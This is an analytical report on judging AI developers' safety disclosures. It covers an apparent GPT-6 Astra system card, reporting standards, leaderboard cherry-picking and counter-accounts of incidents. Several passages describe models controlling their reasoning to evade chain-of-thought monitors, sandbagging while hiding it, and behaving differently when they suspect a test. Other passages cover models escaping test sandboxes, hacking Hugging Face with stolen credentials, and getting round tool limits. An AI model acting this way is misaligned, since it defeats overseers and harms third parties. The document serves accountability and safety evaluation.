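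OpenAI reports the health score well. Long answers tend to score better on this test, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. It also gives the raw score, 68.2, and the average length, 3,185 characters, so readers can check the adjusted score themselves: 68.2 − 1.47 × 1,185/500 = 64.7. Later that month, OpenAI revised Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the original tests, and it recorded this in a change log at the top of the card. A similar error could affect any number in the document, but outsiders can hope to catch it only where they can repeat the test.

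The claim about written reasoning matters because OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out an answer. To measure how well models can control this text, OpenAI gave them exam questions with an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. The AI Security Institute got higher rates in its own evaluation, 93% and 48%, but there was a large increase from Sol to Astra in both tests. OpenAI also has little motive to invent this result, which is bad news for the company because a model that can control its reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI deserves credit for listing the decline in monitorability among the main points at the start of the card.

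The biological claim depends on how to count refusals. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some dangerous questions, so a wrong or missing answer may mean that the model did not know or that it declined to help. OpenAI counts refusals as successes and reports the score both ways. From those two figures one can also calculate the score with refusals left out:

| Test | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes | Threshold |
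|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

How refusals are counted changes the outcome for only one test. On the 60 questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down, Astra got 38 right and declined to answer 16. Its score is below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it otherwise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra on what appears to be the same virology test and got 57.8% with refusals left out. That is close to the 60.2% in the table, and the difference could easily be chance.

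Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, uses this as an example of a value judgement that reads like a technical method. OpenAI had to decide whether it would rather overestimate a model's abilities or miss them. She considers the decision defensible but objects that the card doesn't identify it as a value judgement. She is right about that, although the card does call the adjusted score "conservative" and gives readers what they need to undo the adjustment. The choice is also inconvenient for OpenAI, since a higher score means stricter safeguards.

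A bigger problem is that the adjusted score becomes less informative as refusals increase. A model that refused every question would score 100% even if it knew no biology. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the large jumps in Astra's scores come mostly from safety training rather than new abilities. For this reason, it also used a "helpful-only" version of the model in its tests of more advanced biological skills. Using that version in these four tests would largely solve the problem.

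The claim about misaligned actions comes from a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool, and had each model carry out the next step. A monitoring model then flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. It flagged 34 actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines what it counted, gives the number of tasks, explains how it sampled them and describes four of the flagged cases. The text gives no margin of error, but a rough calculation from the two counts puts the true reduction between about 30% and 70%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

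The monitor that flagged misalignment is a more serious weakness. OpenAI says it judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and elsewhere in the card the company reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitor having less evidence. This would explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught Astra's serious actions less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Such a large gap seems unlikely for actions like deleting files, which are often visible without the reasoning, but an outsider cannot rule it out. OpenAI did check whether Astra behaved better because it suspected a test. When the company excluded tasks where either model voiced such a suspicion, the reduction was 57%.

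The last claim has no number. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor and says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It does not say what it would measure or where the limit is, although it plans to share more about its approach. It may have an internal figure, but readers have no reason to assume so.

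OpenAI already has measures it could use, and which one it picks would matter as much as the figure. In one experiment, it told models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly 100% of such cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 11% for Astra. On a coding test, it caught none of Astra's. A limit based on this measure would have to be very low for Astra to meet it. Limits based on other measures would be easier to meet, since monitors that also saw the model's actions caught every attack on the planted target.

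### What reporting standards ask for

Several groups have listed the details that a published test result should include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They cover how the test relates to a real threat, how it was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people score on the same test, and how the developer interpreted the result. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in someone else's paper.

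STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as readers can see the flaws. A high STREAM score is therefore not evidence that the model is safe or that the developer chose sensible tests.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of STREAM's creators, applied it to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Reporting on individual tests was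 worse than these combined figures suggest. Even for its best-documented tests, the Gemini report at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria.

Two examples from Reed and colleagues show what readers can miss when a report leaves out details. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress, but it used a version where the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which helped create the test, required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, which is more worrying than a modest gain over its predecessor.

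These findings are limited because the three companies were among the most open at the time, STREAM did not yet exist when they wrote their reports, and its creators did the grading, although they invited the companies to object. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The Astra card is consistent with this, since OpenAI gives a threshold next to every biological score. OpenAI does not state there whether it chose the thresholds before seeing the results, which, under STREAM, a report should also do.

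*Audit Cards* (Staufer and colleagues, 2025) argues that reports on AI audits are incomplete and inconsistent because there are no standards for them, and proposes a checklist for describing the circumstances of a test. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the checklist includes the resources available to the testers, such as computing power and access to data, and any independent review of their work. Such details matter because if readers didn't know that Apollo had three days with Astra, for example, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour would look more reassuring than Apollo thought they were.

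For *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gathers published results and shows what is missing from each. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. The researchers also compared 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model and test. The outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none. Some of these gaps may have arisen when the tool collected the data, but that would not obviously explain why developers reported fewer settings than outsiders.

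Repeated measurements are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, but in 52% (94 of 181) of the groups where different organisations had reported the same measure. Not every difference is an error, because the organisations may have used different settings and the 5% threshold does not allow for chance. But it would be unwise to treat a developer's score as accurate to within a few points if nobody else has reported one.

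### Hazards and trade secrets

Developers can reasonably object that some of these details would help attackers or competitors. OpenAI says its published account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report, which contains further details that attackers could use.

Developers can partly solve this problem by redacting less. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a question about a biological weapon that still shows how difficult it is after the pathogen and key steps are removed. Developers can share more sensitive details confidentially. Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for an omission if it confirms that it gave the information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party makes a statement about it. OpenAI partly followed this approach with three detailed attack scenarios that it used to test its safeguards. It left them out of the card but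 shared them with "select trusted third parties". It does not name these parties in the card or report their conclusions.

In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents from providers, so it does not have to rely on what they volunteer. Martino Lena argues that this access is necessary but not enough, since providers still decide which of their judgements to present as judgements. She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such choices arise, and that providers explain what they chose at each one. OpenAI would then have to say openly that it preferred to overestimate Astra's biological abilities.

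Confidential filing lets someone outside the company see an internal number, but it helps the public only if the recipient examines the number and reports back. Readers can also ask whether the reason for secrecy fits the missing detail. The name of a pathogen could help an attacker, but the number of trials, the grader's error rate and the date when the developer set its threshold would hardly help. Filing also doesn't help when the developer hasn't defined the number. For example, an official who asked OpenAI for the file on its monitoring limit could check the limit only if OpenAI had already set one.

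## Tests the developer chose for itself

Even a score that anyone can reproduce may mislead if the developer picked it from several. The developer decides which tests to run, which version of the model to test, how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability, and which results to publish. Each decision can make the system look better even if every published number is true. One way this happens is selective reporting, which means running or considering several tests and publishing only some of the results.

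### Four choices and the traces they leave

A developer can pick tests that its system will probably pass. Readers can sometimes notice this by comparing documents. If the last system card reported twelve tests and the new one omits three of them, the developer should explain why. It may well have a good reason, since a test on which every new model scores nearly 100% no longer shows differences between them. Readers can also check whether the developer's safety framework lists a danger for which the card reports no test.

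The version matters because developers build many versions before release and may change the released one afterwards. A clear report names and dates the tested version. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, gives the two days in January when Apollo Research received early versions. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, but users found it worse than some models ranked below it. A likely reason, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version slightly different from the released one, "optimized for conversationality". It helps to look for wording like this next to a score.

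Models score higher when testers put in more effort, so a developer looks better if its testers try hard to bring out abilities that customers want and less hard to bring out dangerous ones. If a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts, it will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the Institute's experts took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a model of the next generation. Testers who gave up after an hour might have reported a weakness in the older model and none in the newer one. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), the measured miss rate of one safeguard ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how much effort went into the test.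 A report should therefore include the number of attempts, the time, the tools and the testers' expertise, because without them a low score for a dangerous ability only shows that the model can do at least that much.

Readers may be unable to tell that a developer has chosen which results to publish. Phrases like "up to" or "in our best configuration" are sometimes a sign, but usually the only clue is that the developer never states how many tests and versions it tried. "We ran 14 tests on three versions and report all of them" would be a checkable claim, because an inspector with access to the logs could look for unreported tests.

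### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 70 on some test. Measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds fall between 68 and 72. The developer tests each version once and publishes the highest score.

The best score is below some value x only if all ten scores are below x. Let Φ(z) be the chance that a normally distributed measurement falls below a point z standard deviations above the average. Then:

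P(best score < x) = Φ((x − 70)/2)^10

This chance is 50% when Φ is 0.5^(1/10), or 0.933, which corresponds to a score of 73, 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The best score is slightly higher on average, at about 73.1 (70 + 1.54 × 2).

| Versions tested | Average best score | Chance that the best score reaches 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 7% |
| 2 | 71.1 | 13% |
| 5 | 72.3 | 29% |
| 10 | 73.1 | 50% |
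| 27 | 74.0 | 85% |

If the pass mark is 73, every version in the table truly falls short, but a developer with ten versions still has an even chance of publishing a pass. The published score is a real measurement, but repeating the test on the highest-scoring version would give 70 on average.

If the versions really differ, picking the best also finds a better model. Suppose their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten measurements now averages 74.4, and the version that achieved it has an average true score of 72.2, so about half of the gain is real and the rest is luck. When a high score is undesirable, as on a test for a dangerous ability, the developer benefits from publishing the lowest score, and the same arithmetic works in reverse.

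### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models. Some providers were testing many private variants at once. Meta had 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. Providers did not have to make the variants or their scores public.

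The scores of dropped variants stay hidden, so the researchers ran their own trial. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for each score. But this does not answer the criticism, because a provider that picks its best score benefits from chance differences.

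The two sides also disagree about how much a provider gains. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text, but about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box. These figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Most of the disagreement is about how much the variants' scores vary. By the arithmetic above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, while 11 points from 50 variants requires only about 5. LMArena objects that the researchers chose their spread arbitrarily. LMArena's 11-point figure is close to what chance alone would produce with that many votes. Real differences between variants would add to the gain, but LMArena regards that as helping providers find their best model.

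LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky score drifts back towards the true one. Safety tests in a system card usually lack this correction, because the developer runs them before release and then publishes the result.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. The researchers called the private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few providers. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It did not dispute the count of 27. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's public response left out what he considered the paper's most interesting point, that vendors could test dozens of models and publish only the best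 one.

LMArena announced that it would state that every provider may test several variants, mark retired models more clearly, and label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The label would apply only if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel, so a provider with exactly ten variants would avoid it and still gain about 1.5 standard deviations on average. LMArena's plans left out the researchers' first recommendation, to publish every variant's score permanently. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* has a reworded abstract that attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" and no longer names Meta.

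### Choosing the test before seeing the result

Medical researchers have long had a similar problem. A heart trial can measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and much else. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking helpful on each of ten independent measures, it has a 40% chance of looking helpful on at least one. Registering a trial and its main measure in advance is meant to prevent researchers from choosing the favorable measure after seeing the results.

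In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure, but only 2 of the 25 later trials (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials had significant positive results on other heart-related measures, so nearly half might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the main measure at the end.

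All the unregistered trials came before 2000 and all the registered ones after, so anything else that changed around then could have contributed to the fall from 57% to 8%. Choosing at random which trials had to register would have made the two groups similar in other ways. Ordinary heart care improved over the period, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute took a larger part in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations and found, for example, that the share of trials comparing the treatment with a placebo hardly changed. But they state that their design does not allow conclusions about cause.

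Their data also show that registration often came late. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before a 1997 US law created the registry, so the researchers must have registered them partway through. The positive results on other measures are arguably better evidence about selective reporting than the fall is, because they show what researchers could have picked within the same trials.

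AI developers have adopted parts of this practice. A safety framework describes dangerous levels of ability before a new model exists, but a developer can still choose or adjust the test used to decide whether the model has reached one. Readers may not learn when the developer set the pass mark, as with Astra's biology tests. No large developer appears to publish a dated list of tests and pass marks for each model before seeing the results.

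The nearest equivalent may be OpenAI's promise to report tests of monitorability in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models. Monitorability is how well people or programs can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI also added results to the cards of four older models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and is publishing test data and code. These steps make it harder to drop the tests quietly after a bad result like Astra's. But the promise holds only "as long as" such monitoring remains an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, and it includes no pass mark, so OpenAI can keep it whatever the scores are.

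### When a system behaves differently in a test

Fixing the test in advance does not help if the product can recognise it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned on full emissions control only during the test. Researchers who had expected fairly clean cars found nitrogen oxide emissions on the road as much as 35 times the US limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking the Clean Air Act.

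Regulators, not Volkswagen, set the emissions test, and the laboratory results were real measurements of what the cars emitted there. Volkswagen could write software to pass the test because the procedure was fixed and known. Some other manufacturers' diesels also exceeded the limit on the road, though they had no such software, so a product can do better in a test than in use even if nobody has programmed it to cheat.

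An AI model can react to a test without special software, because it may work out from the wording of a task that the situation is artificial. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models' awareness of tests had risen within months from near zero to almost the level of American models.

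The evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. That effect reversed when the stated purpose was wrong.

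An outside experiment found a large effect that made the model look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result may be compatible with OpenAI's, since the added line also hinted at what the test was for. peralice calls the work tentative and tried only the most telling wording change from an earlier post, so a typical change may have a smaller effect.

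For a reader, how much a model's suspicion of being tested changes the result matters more than how often the suspicion occurs. cheema (2026) makes this criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic reports that in 43% of transcripts from its automated audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the card has little on whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI did a more useful check on Astra, leaving out tasks where a model voiced suspicion, but this misses any suspicion a model does not write down.

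Without such a comparison, even experts can disagree about what an improvement means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. Only better training would give much reason to expect the same improvement in real use.

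### When a developer's own tests are better

The best argument for self-chosen tests is that the developer knows how its system fails. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks inside the company, OpenAI paused the model's use and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. An outsider who had not seen the incidents would have struggled to write the tests.

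Fixed public tests also become less informative over time, both because questions leak into training data and because developers learn what a popular test rewards. Singh and colleagues showed how strong this second effect can be by training a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of data from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that the result does not apply to its live leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. This is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but it strengthens the case against relying on fixed tests.

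A developer can also use records that nobody else has. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI uses its own production data to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. In these simulations, models suspected they were being tested about as often as they do in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method beat a forecast based on the previous model in 8 of 11 comparisons, and it beat a forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 comparisons. With so few comparisons, a method no better than its rival would still win at least 8 of 11 about one time in nine.

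These advantages matter to readers only if they can tell that the developer used its knowledge to look for faults rather than to avoid finding them. The developer should settle on the test and the pass mark before it sees the result, and be able to prove when it did so. It can give the questions to a regulator or an outside tester instead of publishing them. It should report how many versions and tests it tried, including the failures. When it introduces a better test, it should run the old one alongside it at least once, so readers can see whether an improvement comes from the model or from the new test.

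The developer should also compare its test results with what happens in use, much as bank supervisors compare forecasts from banks' own risk models with later losses. Researchers exposed Volkswagen this way, and the comparison works even if the test is secret. For example, a developer might predict before release that its system will delete files without permission in 2 of every 10,000 tasks. If the logs later show 20 in every 10,000, either the test was too easy or the system behaved differently during the test, and readers should trust the developer's next prediction less. The developer usually holds the logs too, so it would have to publish the bad figure itself or let someone else count the deletions.

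## What a report leaves out: lessons from sustainability reporting

A developer can choose its tests fairly, report every score accurately, and still mislead readers by leaving out what went wrong elsewhere. Sustainability reports, in which companies describe their own environmental and social record, can mislead in the same way. Researchers have compared many of these reports with outside records, and one of their methods also works on AI documents, with some changes.

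### Four kinds of omission

Suppose that the developer of a CV-screening system publishes a self-assessment. It could leave things out in four ways:

- a missing topic: the developer covers accuracy but not cybersecurity, although the AI Act has requirements for both;
- a narrowed scope: it tested only English CVs, although it sells the system in twelve countries;
- a missing bad event: it doesn't mention that a customer switched the system off after it rejected every applicant with a career break;
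- a total that hides its parts: it reports errors on 2% of 10,000 CVs, but the rate was 9.6% for the 500 applicants over 60 and 1.6% for everyone else.

A reader can find a missing topic by comparing the document with the list of requirements. A narrowed scope often shows in the wording, such as "on English-language CVs". If the document gives only a single average, the reader should ask who is most likely to suffer the errors. A missing event may not show in the document at all, so the reader needs another source.

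A developer can legitimately limit a report's scope if it states the limit and has a sensible reason for it. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic tells readers that the document leaves out the incident in AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 and that the company plans to assess that incident too, which it has since done.

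Readers can also check whether a limit on what a report covers excludes good news as well as bad. A system card that stops at the release date leaves out later successes as well as later accidents. If the developer adds customers' praise from after the release but not their complaints, the date is not the real reason the complaints are missing.

### What researchers found in sustainability reports

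Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra*, looked for events missing from the 2007 reports of 23 energy and mining companies. All the reports had the top grades, A or A+, under the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a widely used standard that requires companies to cover both good and bad aspects of their performance. Five researchers searched newspapers, journals and the websites of campaign groups and public agencies for problems such as spills, explosions and conflicts with local residents. An event counted only if it fell under a GRI indicator, was well documented and appeared in at least two independent sources. The researchers found 116 such events.

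The companies clearly reported about 12 of these events (10%) and left out about 63 (54%). They covered the other 41 or so, but so briefly or one-sidedly that readers could hardly recognise the problem. BP stated plainly that it had paid a $12 million fine in Alaska. The German energy company RWE, which the European Commission was investigating for abusing its market position, wrote about its commitment to fair competition and mentioned only that the Commission wanted independent companies to run its networks. Lack of space can't explain the gaps, since there were about five events per company and the average report was over 100 pages.

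The 10% figure may be somewhat harsh, because Boiral accepted articles that appeared after 2007, and some companies may have finished their reports before all the facts came out. Whether a company is playing down an event or defending itself is also a matter of judgement. US regulators had listed a mine run by Teck Cominco as the country's top toxic polluter, and the company replied in its report that 99.9% of its "releases" were piles of rock stored on site. Boiral treats this as playing down the pollution, but the company did mention the ranking and gave a reason readers could look into. It did not explicitly mention that local residents planned to sue it over more than 770 alleged violations.

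The study covers two industries in one year and has no comparison group of reports with lower grades, so it can't show how common such omissions are elsewhere or whether reports with higher grades leave out less. But a top grade did not guarantee that a company had reported its worst events, even though outsiders had also checked most of the reports.

A company can also hide a bad total by reporting only the good parts. In *Strategic environmental disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) studied a voluntary US register of cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The 1992 law behind the register (available on the US government's site govinfo) required companies to certify the accuracy of their own information and allowed them to use it "to demonstrate achieved reductions". Kim and Lyon compared these reports with the companies' actual emissions and found that participants had reported reductions while increasing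 their emissions. Companies that stayed out of the register did better at cutting emissions.

This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a power company modernises two of its ten plants, and each then emits 100,000 tonnes less a year. The other eight each emit 50,000 tonnes more. The company can truthfully report a cut of 200,000 tonnes, although its total emissions have risen by 200,000. The study can't show what the participants would have emitted without their projects, and companies chose whether to join, so the register did not necessarily increase anyone's emissions.

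AI developers' figures can have the same gap. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor on the same set of tasks. If users then gave Astra three times as many tasks, the total would rise by about 40%. A rate is the right figure for comparing two models, but people whose files are deleted may care more about the total.

An index can make a missing topic look covered. Baker's *That companies are making false sustainability claims isn't the scandal* cites research from Vienna University on companies that reported under the GRI. Of these, 86% said they had reported on the top workforce indicators, but only 11% fully met the indicators' requirements. The test is strict, because a company that gave most of the required data would fail it. Still, if an AI developer publishes a table matching each legal requirement to a section of its document,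 it is worth reading a few of those sections.

Counting topics can mislead even when every section is complete. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied 4,750 listed companies based in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They compared the share of relevant environmental impacts that each company disclosed with the share of its estimated damage that those impacts caused. A company that disclosed eight of its ten impacts would look less open if the other two caused 90% of the damage. They found that more damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, especially where they were more exposed to scrutiny. This correlation doesn't prove that scrutiny made companies more open, but it suggests that readers should look for gaps in the documents of little-known developers as well as the most notorious ones, since a little-known developer may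 have more room to be selective.

Reading thousands of reports by hand is impractical, so Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, trained a language model to do it. They applied it to reports from companies that had publicly supported a voluntary standard for disclosing climate risks. They concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk and that companies mainly reported information of little importance to investors. The method analyzes only what companies wrote, so it can find vague sentences and topics with little coverage, but finding a spill that a company left out still requires Boiral's kind of search.

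### Building a counter-account

A counter-account is a record of events compiled from outside sources and compared with what an organisation reported about itself. Boiral's method turns into five steps, the last of which is an addition for AI:

1. Fix the developer, the period and the documents before starting. Treat each dated update as a separate document.
2. List known events from news reports, regulators, court files, incident databases and the people affected. Look for two independent sources for each.
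3. Look up each event in the developer's documents. Search for the date, the model and general terms such as "unauthorised access", because the developer may not name the organisation affected.
4. Classify the event as reported, softened or absent. It is reported if someone who read only that document would understand what happened and how serious it was. If the stated scope legitimately excludes the event, note this instead of calling it absent.
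5. Record who discovered the event and when each party made it public.

The second step is easy to get wrong because many apparently separate sources go back to one. The OECD's incident database has an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which covers three break-ins between April and July and has an AI-generated summary. News organisations covered the same events. Because the news came from Anthropic's own announcement, the database and ten newspaper articles may amount to one source. An event that the developer announced itself still belongs on the list, but it can't show whether the developer would have admitted something that outsiders already knew.

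### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to have no internet access except through a program, Artifactory, that fetched software packages for them. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the open internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its production database to get them.

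*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to 11 July and reports that Hugging Face shut the models out two days later. On 16 July, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported that an autonomous AI agent had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

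In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) clearly reported the intrusion, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". It named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved and acknowledged that the models had used stolen credentials. The headline is less clear. It says the two companies are partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation", so someone who read only the headline would not learn that OpenAI's models had attacked its partner. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it gave no date, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI knew before Hugging Face went public.

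OpenAI disclosed other events in stages. On 28 July, it added that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and into "a few accounts" during other evaluations, without giving an exact number for the latter. In a later technical report, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used Artifactory in May to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and that in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. Neither event appears in the July statement or its updates, although both bear on whether OpenAI had warning signs before the intrusion.

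This has a plausible innocent explanation. OpenAI labelled its first findings preliminary and promised a fuller report, which it published. By 21 July, its staff may not have connected the earlier events with the intrusion. A company that waits until it knows everything will report late, so some gaps in a quick first statement are acceptable.

The date of the comparison matters for the same reason. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's 23 pages with OpenAI's short update. This fairly described what readers had on 29 July, but it would be unfair to judge OpenAI's whole account by it after the technical report came out.

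### Unintended actions at Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed.

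The count of three was too low. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the model did, but the search missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found this set and a fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and reported no others "of similar or worse severity".

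The larger search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check. But a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence it could be missing up to about half. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like. And the phrase about severity leaves open whether there were less severe cases.

A month later, Anthropic published some lesser cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated 9 October, describes four kinds of action on real systems:

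- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

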